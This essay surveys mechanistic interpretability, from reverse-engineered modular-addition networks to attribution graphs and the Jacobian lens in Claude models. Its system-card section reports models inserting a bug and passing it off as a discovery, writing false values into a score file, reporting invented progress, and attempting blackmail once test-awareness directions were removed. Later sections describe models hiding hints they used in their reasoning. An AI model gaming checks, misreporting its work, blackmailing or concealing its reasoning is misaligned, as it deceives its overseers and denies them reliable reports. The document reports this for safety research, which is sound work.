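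The argument is a reason to think that a successful account is roughly right, but it doesn't rule out a different account that succeeds equally well. In the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, both XOR algorithms passed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test is stricter than an interchange intervention because it requires predicting the activations themselves. In the original XOR network, the OR-first account predicts only whether the first neuron's value is above zero, while an account in which that neuron counts the 1s predicts its exact value of 0, 1 or 2. Interchange interventions that check only the final answer don't distinguish these accounts, but the counting account does better on the stricter test. The OR-first account is still true at the coarser precision, so the stricter test gives a unique answer here only because it also sets how much detail the account must include.

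## What has been reconstructed in small networks

Both algorithms for XOR passed the same tests on a network with six hidden neurons. Researchers have worked much longer on a larger network that does addition, and have revised their account of it several times since 2023. Anyone can train such a network on one graphics card in minutes, so rival teams have been able to check one another's claims, sometimes on the same networks.

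### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is addition that starts again from 0 on reaching a fixed limit, the modulus. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The network soon memorised the answers for those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on the pairs it had not been trained on. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

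Nanda and colleagues claimed to have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm behind this success. It treats each number as an angle. Modulo 5, for example, the numbers sit 72 degrees apart on a circle, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. These add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees. That is the position of 2, which equals 3 + 4 modulo 5.

The network works with the cosines and sines of these angles, and combines them as in school trigonometry:

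cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The number 3 has the coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 has (0.31, −0.95). The two formulas turn these into (−0.81, 0.59), the coordinates of 2. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2π(a + b − c)/5)

For 3 + 4, the score is 1 at c = 2, about 0.31 at c = 1 and c = 3, and about −0.81 at c = 0 and c = 4, so the answer is 2, the value of c with the highest score.

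With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network widens this gap by using several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, each step from one number to the next covers k times the angle, so different numbers end up side by side. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

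Several tests supported the account. The five frequencies accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple combinations of sines and cosines, and the accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network clearly worse. Removing everything except those five cut its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by 70 per cent. The loss was already tiny, so this hardly affected the answers, but it suggests that the parts the account leaves out were not helping.

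The account also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues took copies of the network from different stages of training and tested each one twice, first using only the five frequencies and then using everything else. The network began to depend on the five frequencies after about 1,400 passes, while its answers to new pairs were still poor. Those answers improved suddenly after about 9,400 passes, as training removed the memorised answers. The team could follow this process but could not predict when the improvement would come.

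### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They used the name "clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found. The clock has to multiply one number's cosine by the other's, and they thought attention made this possible. They then held attention constant, so that a network could only average the positions of the two numbers before passing the result to its neurons. These networks also learned to add, but by a different method.

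The pair 3 and 4 adds up to 2 modulo 5, and its midpoint lies at 252 degrees. The pair 2 and 0 also adds up to 2, but its midpoint lies at 72 degrees, directly across the centre. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza. The network must identify this line regardless of which side of the centre the midpoint is on, and its neurons can do this by computing absolute values. A midpoint near the centre gives a weak signal, so the score in the pizza algorithm is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre, |cos(π(a − b)/5)|.

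| Possible answer | Clock, 3 + 4 or 2 + 0 | Pizza, 3 + 4 | Pizza, 2 + 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | −0.65 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.65 | −0.25 |

Both algorithms give the right answer, but only the pizza algorithm's scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell them apart. When they isolated single circles in a network with constant attention, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for 75 per cent. With one circle, the network answered about 33 per cent of pairs correctly and failed completely at certain distances. With three circles, it answered about 91 per cent correctly, because the circles were weak at different distances.

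As Zhong and colleagues let the attention vary more, the networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock, and some may have used both. But of the transformers that had learned the task perfectly, only 34 per cent of those with one layer and between 6 and 12 per cent of deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of those for later. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Part of the discrepancy may come from Zhong and colleagues' strict cut-off, which required a network's main patterns to be almost perfect waves.

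### A common scheme

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza are two versions of one scheme. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that any whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified by its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. For example, several numbers in that range leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

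This exact method doesn't work for 59 or 113, which are prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. A neuron tuned to one frequency is active for a set of answers that lie near one another on that frequency's circle. Each frequency picks out a different set, and the right answer is the number that belongs to all of them. Networks may compute these sets in different ways.

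The proposal goes beyond earlier findings by implying that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. The counts in trained networks fitted this well. In networks of one to four layers, with and without attention, McCracken and colleagues could often replace the neurons with simple waves and keep the accuracy at 100 per cent. The deeper transformers needed a more complicated formula after the first layer.

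In December 2025, a largely overlapping team went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded a pizza network and a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined the totals that the neurons compute before setting negative ones to zero. In both networks, these totals formed a filled disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. Clock networks were also most active for pairs of nearby numbers, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as the distinguishing feature of pizza networks. After training hundreds more networks, the team concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

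This conclusion does not contradict the original measurements, because Nanda and colleagues found the angle of the sum in the neurons' outputs, while the disc is in their inputs. It casts doubt on the claim that attention has already added the angles before the neurons receive any input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, had meanwhile found that a network's final scores are a poor guide to its method. In their main pizza network, the clock formula accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the final scores, compared with 86 per cent for the pizza formula. A weaker wave at twice the main frequency compensated for the pizza method's difficulty with numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

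Whether clock and pizza are "the same algorithm" also depends on how much detail an account has to include. "It finds the answer that belongs to every set" may be true of both, but we need the more detailed account to predict that a pizza network with only one circle will fail on numbers that are far apart. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why adding a layer makes some networks use far fewer frequencies, or how many neurons each frequency needs.

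### Networks that learn to combine shuffles

The clock inspired a more general account, which has held up less well. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the ways of shuffling a pack of cards. Researchers trained networks to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle with the same effect. Modular addition is the simplest case, because adding a number rotates the circle.

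Bilal Chughtai and two colleagues proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that these networks combine shuffles much as the clock combines angles. A shuffle, like a turn of a circle, can be represented by a matrix, a small table of numbers. On this account, the network stores matrices for the shuffles, multiplies the matrices for the two shuffles it receives, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer.

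Dashiell Stander and three colleagues examined networks trained in the same way and reached a different conclusion. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), they report finding no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of whether a shuffle involves an even or odd number of swaps. They think the networks use cosets, which are sets of shuffles that have something in common. Suppose there are three cards. If the first shuffle moves the top card to the middle and the second moves the middle card to the bottom, together they move the top card to the bottom. Only two of the six possible shuffles do that, and knowing where one other card ends up settles which of the two it is.

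Stander and colleagues also explained why the earlier account had looked right. They proved that a network that counts shared cosets will produce scores that correlate with those from the matrices. Evidence about the scores therefore couldn't decide between the accounts. Deciding required checking whether the matrices were in the weights. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues tried to unify the two accounts. McCracken and colleagues treat cosets as the exact case of their approximate sets, and conjecture that networks use such sets for every group. They have support for this only from modular addition and shuffling, the groups with the least and most structure.

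### Scoring an account by the proofs it permits

These disputes lasted partly because each team chose its own tests. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a common test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They reasoned that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input. In the caps-lock network, for example, capitals alone push an applicant over the lender's limit, which proves that the lender refuses every form typed entirely in capitals, whatever the applicant owes. A better account allows a shorter proof and a higher guaranteed accuracy.

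Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks use attention to weight the numbers, and adding one to a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. They then copy the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. The hardest inputs are those like 50, 49, 49, 49, where the correct answer, 50, gets only 53 per cent of the weight. Someone who knows this can concentrate on the hard inputs and reason about the rest.

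The team wrote 102 kinds of proof, which used different amounts of this account. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | Calculations needed | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million sequences | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate attention from copying, and check only sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the account in place of checks | about 2 million | 70.2% |

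The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening it further lowers the guarantee much more, because the account of the network is not exact. Each part of the network also has small effects that nobody can explain, which Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. A proof has to allow for the worst case. Suppose a hundred parts each shift a score by up to 0.01. If the shifts are unrelated, they will mostly cancel and typically total about 0.1 at most, but a proof that includes no information about them must allow for a total of 1. Some of the shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy of practically zero for networks that were almost always right.

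Yip and colleagues applied the method to modular addition. Nanda's and Zhong's teams had described what goes into the layer of ordinary neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. According to Yip and colleagues, the neurons in a pizza network estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, one for each neuron. When they tried every input in their main network, the estimates were off by 3 to 5 per cent. Working from the weights without trying the inputs, they could prove only that the error was below 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency.

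The large difference doesn't show that the account is wrong. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, and these errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues had no quick way to prove how much. A bad score may therefore reflect only the limits of the available mathematics, although a good score is strong evidence for an account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that one can score any causal-mechanistic explanation this way, however researchers arrived at it. That would make the score useful for comparing rival accounts, at least for networks small enough to permit a proof.

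### Training a language model to be legible

Each of these networks does one narrow task. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted circuits they could follow in a model that handles ordinary text, so they changed the training. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models on computer code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, which left nearly all the weights in the finished model at zero and each neuron with only a few connections. To find the circuit for a task, they removed parts of the model until they had the smallest set of parts that still did the task well.

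These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller across the tasks than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text about equally well. When Gao and colleagues removed the circuit for a task and left everything else in place, the model did the task badly, so no other pathway was enough by itself.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text in a program with the right mark, single or double, to match the one that opened it. The circuit has four steps:

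1. The model records single and double quotation marks in separate places in its activations.
2. One neuron responds to either kind of mark, and another is positive for one kind and negative for the other.
3. At the end of the text, attention uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's value from there.
4. The model predicts the closing mark of that kind.

This is about as clear as a reconstruction of a language model's behaviour has been, but a sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense one of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping the circuits legible in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas leading models have many billions.

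A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that one can individually explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones. A weight can take part in several circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation that fits one task may be incomplete.

### From these models to ordinary ones

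Researchers have reconstructed what some small trained networks do in enough detail to replace most of the neurons with formulas or to prove how accurate the network is. These results are weaker evidence that the same can be done for larger networks. Researchers already knew the mathematics of addition and shuffling, so they could recognise sine waves and cosets in the small networks, but nobody has a comparable theory of how to judge an essay. They could also check an account of addition on every possible input, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for that.

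Forcing most of a sparse model's weights to zero changes what it can learn, so a dense model may close quotation marks by another method, or by several at once. Even a perfect account of the sparse model would then be false of the dense one. Gao and colleagues have tried to connect the two with "bridges", which translate the activations of an existing dense model into those of a sparse one and back. They train the sparse model and the bridges together so that a mixture of layers from both models still predicts text well. The bridges are linear, so they can do less of the computation themselves than nonlinear ones could. But even when the translation works, the two models can still compute differently within a layer.

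Some findings seem to carry over to language models. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B also adds with several circles in parallel, and it uses the same mechanism for ordinary sums as for questions such as which month comes six months after August. However, this mechanism is based on the number ten for both months and weekdays, whereas the account of the small networks, applied unchanged, would predict a circle of twelve for months and a circle of seven for weekdays.

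## What has been reconstructed in large language models

The accounts of modular addition cover every question those networks can receive. For large language models, researchers usually try to explain only how one model produced one word of one answer. The most detailed of these accounts are Anthropic's attribution graphs, diagrams that trace an output back to the prompt through the features that contributed to it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was then selling.

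### A replacement model with more legible parts

Features usually come from sparse autoencoders, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out that the path from one such feature to the next is hard to follow, because each feature typically combines a great many neurons and every neuron applies its own fixed function. They explored transcoders instead. A transcoder learns to predict the output of a layer of neurons from the same input, but it has many more units than the layer, and only a few of them are active at a time.

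Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. If x_k is a token's list of numbers at layer k, the features there have the activations

a_k = T(E_k x_k)

and the transcoder predicts that the neurons of layer k will add

D_{1→k} a_1 + D_{2→k} a_2 + … + D_{k→k} a_k

E and D are tables of weights, and T sets anything below a threshold to zero. Training penalises the transcoder for inaccurate predictions and for using many features at once.

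Substituting these predictions for the neurons produces a replacement model, which can be compared with the original by checking how often both give the same most likely next token. For a small 18-layer language model, using a transcoder with 10 million features, the two agreed on 50 per cent of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had kept only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. The error in the predictions themselves, on a scale where zero is a perfect copy, was about 11.5 per cent for the small model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features.

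A model that matches the original on half of such prompts is not behaviourally faithful enough to stand in for it, so the researchers build a separate, corrected version for each prompt they study.

### Tracing one prompt

To make the corrected version, the researchers run the original model on the prompt and copy its attention, meaning how much each token drew on each earlier one. At every layer, they also add an error term equal to the difference between what the neurons produced and what the transcoder predicted. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original, but this isn't evidence for the account, because the researchers supplied whatever was missing.

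With attention fixed, the features' effects on one another simply add up. A feature s contributes to a later feature t the amount

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} is the weight of the connection between them. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2, and the weight of its connection to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1 to "Texas".

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of such connections. An automatic procedure removes the parts that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by about a fifth. The researchers then label each remaining feature by looking at texts that activate it, and group the features that seem to play the same role on this prompt. They do the grouping by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

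### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out the state first, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "Dallas" contribute to features for "Texas", and features for "capital" contribute to features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features then lead to features that promote the word "Austin". They also found that the model uses a shortcut alongside these steps.

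These findings describe the corrected replacement, so the researchers tested them on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, its completions were no longer capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". This swap changed the answer to "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with places that are not American states also worked, but sometimes required a larger change to the activations.

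These experiments are strong evidence that "Texas" was an intermediate step, but weaker evidence about how much the answer depended on it. Suppose the two-step route adds 3 to the score for "Austin" and the shortcut adds 2. A swap at normal strength gives "Sacramento" 3 and leaves "Austin" with 2, so the answer changes. If the two-step route instead adds 2 and the shortcut adds 3, the same swap fails, but doubling its strength gives "Sacramento" 4 and changes the answer. A researcher who increases the strength until the answer changes will therefore see "Sacramento" in both cases. To learn each route's share, she would have to fix the strength beforehand.

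The account also has gaps by the standard of the algorithmic view. It shows that "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin", but not how the model looks up the fact. It also covers only one output. One of the features labelled "Texas" responds to Texan law and government, which is irrelevant to this question. The label is good enough here, but it could mislead someone who relied on it for a prompt about Texan courts.

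### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They published cases chosen from the successes, so readers can't tell from these how often the model reasons in steps. They found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the rhyming poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have no feature for some of the planned words.

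Attention is a large part of what is missing. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", which is obvious, but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. It probably did so because the word came after "Aunt". The graph can't include this step because the researchers copy the attention from the original run.

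The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the correct option, but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

In other cases the error terms are the obstacle. The researchers asked the model to write a malicious program, disguising the request with scrambled letters and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, which have no interpretation, so they could not trace the refusal back to what the model had recognised in the request.

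Matching the original model's activations also doesn't guarantee matching its steps. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the corrected replacement model, made the same changes in the original, and compared the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

Cross-layer features can also merge steps. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves the match for Copenhagen blank, transcoders trained separately on each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" over several layers, the graph misrepresents the process.

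Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the method, and their work is presented on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. This makes it unlikely that the graphs depend on one team's code, but it doesn't show that the published graphs are complete. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, accept that researchers have found circuits for multi-step reasoning, but judge the field far from explaining everything these models do.

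### Whether the features are the right units

A graph built from badly chosen features will mislead even where the tracing is accurate. But Ameisen and colleagues report that transcoder features were easier to interpret and gave more accurate reconstructions than the simplest alternative, the original neurons with the weakly active ones ignored.

Sparse autoencoders have done worse against other simple methods. For example, linear probes beat them at detecting harmful intent. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful for reconstruction because, unlike probes, they don't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for, such as Texas in the Dallas prompt. But most designs missed nearly all of the true features in the artificial test described earlier.

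Thomas Heap and three colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). An automatic procedure rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. This is probably because text itself is full of patterns. Even a random layer preserves some information about which word it received, so an autoencoder can recover a feature for that word even though the network does nothing useful with it. An intelligible label is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned to use a concept. The interventions in the Dallas case avoid this weakness.

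Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders tended to have narrower features. This is one reason researchers group features by hand, but a group that fits one prompt may need different members for the next, which makes it hard to say when two prompts involve the same mechanism.

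The labels can also be wrong. For two-digit addition, the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 possible sums, and they found that they had mislabelled many features when they had looked only at examples of text. Few subjects allow such a check, so Pafla and colleagues' worry about imposed concepts applies more strongly to other subjects.

### Intermediate concepts in many prompts

In July 2026, Anthropic published a study that tests a similar claim on many prompts at once. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, don't trace connections between features. They ask which words an activation makes the model more likely to use, either immediately or later in the text. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at layer k would change those in the final layer, and averages the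 result over many positions in a thousand texts:

J_k = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_k

Here h_k stands for the activations at layer k. Combining J_k with the table that converts final activations into word scores gives one direction in the activations for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The averaging removes effects that an activation has only in one particular text.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gives "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activations' values along the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

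They repeated this with 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer appropriate to the new concept in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These figures resemble an interchange intervention accuracy for a simple algorithm that finds the intermediate concept and then answers the question about it. A wrong algorithm scored 62.5 per cent in the XOR network, which had only two possible outputs. Luck could hardly explain 70 per cent here, because the new answer had to rank above every other word in the vocabulary. Unlike the unrestricted translations in the mango experiment, this one could not have supplied an algorithm that the model lacked, because its directions come from average effects on other texts and the swap changes the activations only along two of them.

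The direction for "spider" might still partly overlap with the one for "8", in which case the swap would put the answer in directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, as expected if the model computes the concept first and uses it to find the answer.

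They also checked whether the lens had found the part of the representation that affects the answer. Without using the lens, they averaged the activations from several prompts that imply the same intermediate concept. They then split this average into a part made up of lens directions, which held roughly 10 to 15 per cent of its variation, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, but in only 6 per cent when they kept the lens directions at their normal values. The remainder therefore had very little effect on this task except through the lens directions.

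These results come closer than the Dallas graph to an account of a general ability, because the model can use one representation to answer many questions. In prompts about France, replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. Swaps were less reliable across a wider range of concepts. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 involving countries, months, animals and number words, and the model gave the intended new answer in 76 of them, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst, and failures were most common where the lens had detected the original concept only weakly.

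Even when the swaps succeed, they identify only the values that pass from one step to the next, not the operations performed on them. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects the three. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't yet know what causes a concept to appear in the lens. On the algorithmic view, we have some of an algorithm's variables, and good evidence that they matter, but we lack most of the rules that connect them.

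Their study's title refers to global workspace theory, a proposal in neuroscience that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that patterns built from a few lens directions, which they call the J-space, play a similar role in Claude. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. The J-space accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. When the researchers removed the strongest lens directions over a wide range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 got almost none of the two-step questions right, but its score on a multiple-choice test of knowledge barely changed.

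Much of the model's work must therefore happen elsewhere, which can mislead an interpreter. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens had shown "Spanish" in both tasks, but swapping the word changed the output in only one. An interpreter who concluded from the lens that the word was causing the model to write Spanish would have been wrong.

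Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the same models. They can try the lens on open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example that way. This makes the readings more credible, but the claim about reasoning depends on the swaps, which other teams would have to repeat on a similar scale.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic also uses evidence of this kind when it tests models for release, and publishes its findings in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and its behaviour in safety tests. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 discusses a test in which the model searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model didn't mention these results and reported some invented progress in the field instead. Its output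 doesn't show how it interpreted them. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model's activations as it read the search results, the leading words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". An injection here is text planted to manipulate a model, so the model had apparently taken the results for an attack.

They found similar signs in Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. In one session, the model was asked to find a bug, failed, and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens gave "panic" at the point where the model changed course, and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another case, the model edited a file of scores rather than improving the system the scores measured, and the lens gave "manipulation" as it typed the false values.

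Such readings help decide which transcripts a person should examine. They are weaker evidence than a swap, since the word "Spanish" was readable even where it had no influence on the output. Gurnee and colleagues did intervene in one safety test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who plans to shut the model down is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model said it was being tested in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

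Recognising the test was therefore one cause of the model's good behaviour, but the model still declined in most of the altered runs, on the ground that blackmail is wrong. Like the earlier experiment on recognising tests, this one is useful for prediction and control. It identifies one factor and estimates its effect, but it does not reconstruct an algorithm, because it does not show how the model weighed that factor against its other reasons for refusing.

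A reading without alarming words also would not show that a model is safe. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model might carry out well-practised misconduct without using the J-space, much as it continued to write Spanish without it. Lindsey and colleagues had said that finding nothing wrong in attribution graphs should reassure us only a little, because there is a significant chance that the graphs would miss the dangerous part of the computation.

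## Whether a model's own account of its reasoning counts

Tracing one answer through a model's features takes a lot of work and often fails. It is much easier to ask the model how it reached the answer, or to read the reasoning it wrote along the way. Whether such text counts as a reconstruction depends on how well it matches the process that produced the answer. For decades, psychologists have studied the same problem in people's explanations of their own choices.

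### People's reports of their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row in a shop and asked passers-by which pair was the best. Forty per cent of people chose the pair on the far right, and only 12 per cent chose the one on the far left. When asked why, people praised the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have made a difference. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and instead name a cause that seems plausible.

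Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson often asked participants for something they could not have known. The experimenters found out what mattered by comparing many people, while each participant saw only her own case. If position had no effect, a quarter of the shoppers would still have chosen the pair on the right. So of every 40 who chose it, perhaps 25 would have done so anyway, and they may have been right to deny that position influenced them. But the objection doesn't justify the reasons they gave, because no pair was better than the others.

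Later work suggests that the accuracy of people's accounts of their reasoning depends heavily on how one asks. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people who think aloud while solving a problem report fairly accurately what they are attending to, but that people who have to explain afterwards why they did something often work out an answer instead of remembering one. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in which participants defend a choice of photograph they never made, but had an interviewer help some of them describe in detail how they had chosen. Those participants noticed the switch in 80 per cent of cases.

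### How a model says it adds

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. According to the attribution graph, the model used two parallel paths. One estimated the total from a number near 36 and a number near 60, and the other found the last digit from a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Together, an estimate of roughly 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, and adding the tens.

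Carrying the one is a correct method, so the explanation is plausible and could also serve as a justification. It isn't faithful, because the graph contains no such step. The model probably learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training adjusted its weights until it got sums right by whatever method worked, while its explanations come from text in which people describe what they learned at school.

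An explanation that a model gives after its answer can't have helped produce that answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the model's input, so it may help produce the answer.

The model may still ignore what it has written. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that calculates the longest side of a right-angled triangle as 16 and then, without comment, adds up the sides using the correct length, 13. If the other sides are 5 and 12, the written figure would have given a perimeter of 33 instead of 30, so the 13 must have come from a computation the model did not write down. Researchers can check for this by cutting the working short or inserting a mistake, then seeing whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 and found that the answers depended on the working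 much more in some tasks than in others.

### Planting a hint

A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning leaves out something important. Researchers look for such omissions by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions using it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A or a line of data that contains the answer. They counted only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

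These percentages cover only the answers that a hint changed. If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the model mentions it in 10 of those 40, the model scores 25 per cent, but the score doesn't cover the working behind the other 60 answers. Chen and colleagues also found that working that left out the hint tended to be longer than working that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that the working is faithful. When they rewarded models in training for following the hints, the models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

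Barez and colleagues conclude from such results that a chain of thought is useful for communication, but that nobody should treat it as an explanation of the model without further checks, such as interventions. They call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they disclose all the relevant causes. A step fails the second requirement if reversing it leaves the answer unchanged. In one of their examples, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote several steps that ended in 4, including some invented arithmetic, and an analysis of its internals indicated that those steps had little effect on the answer.

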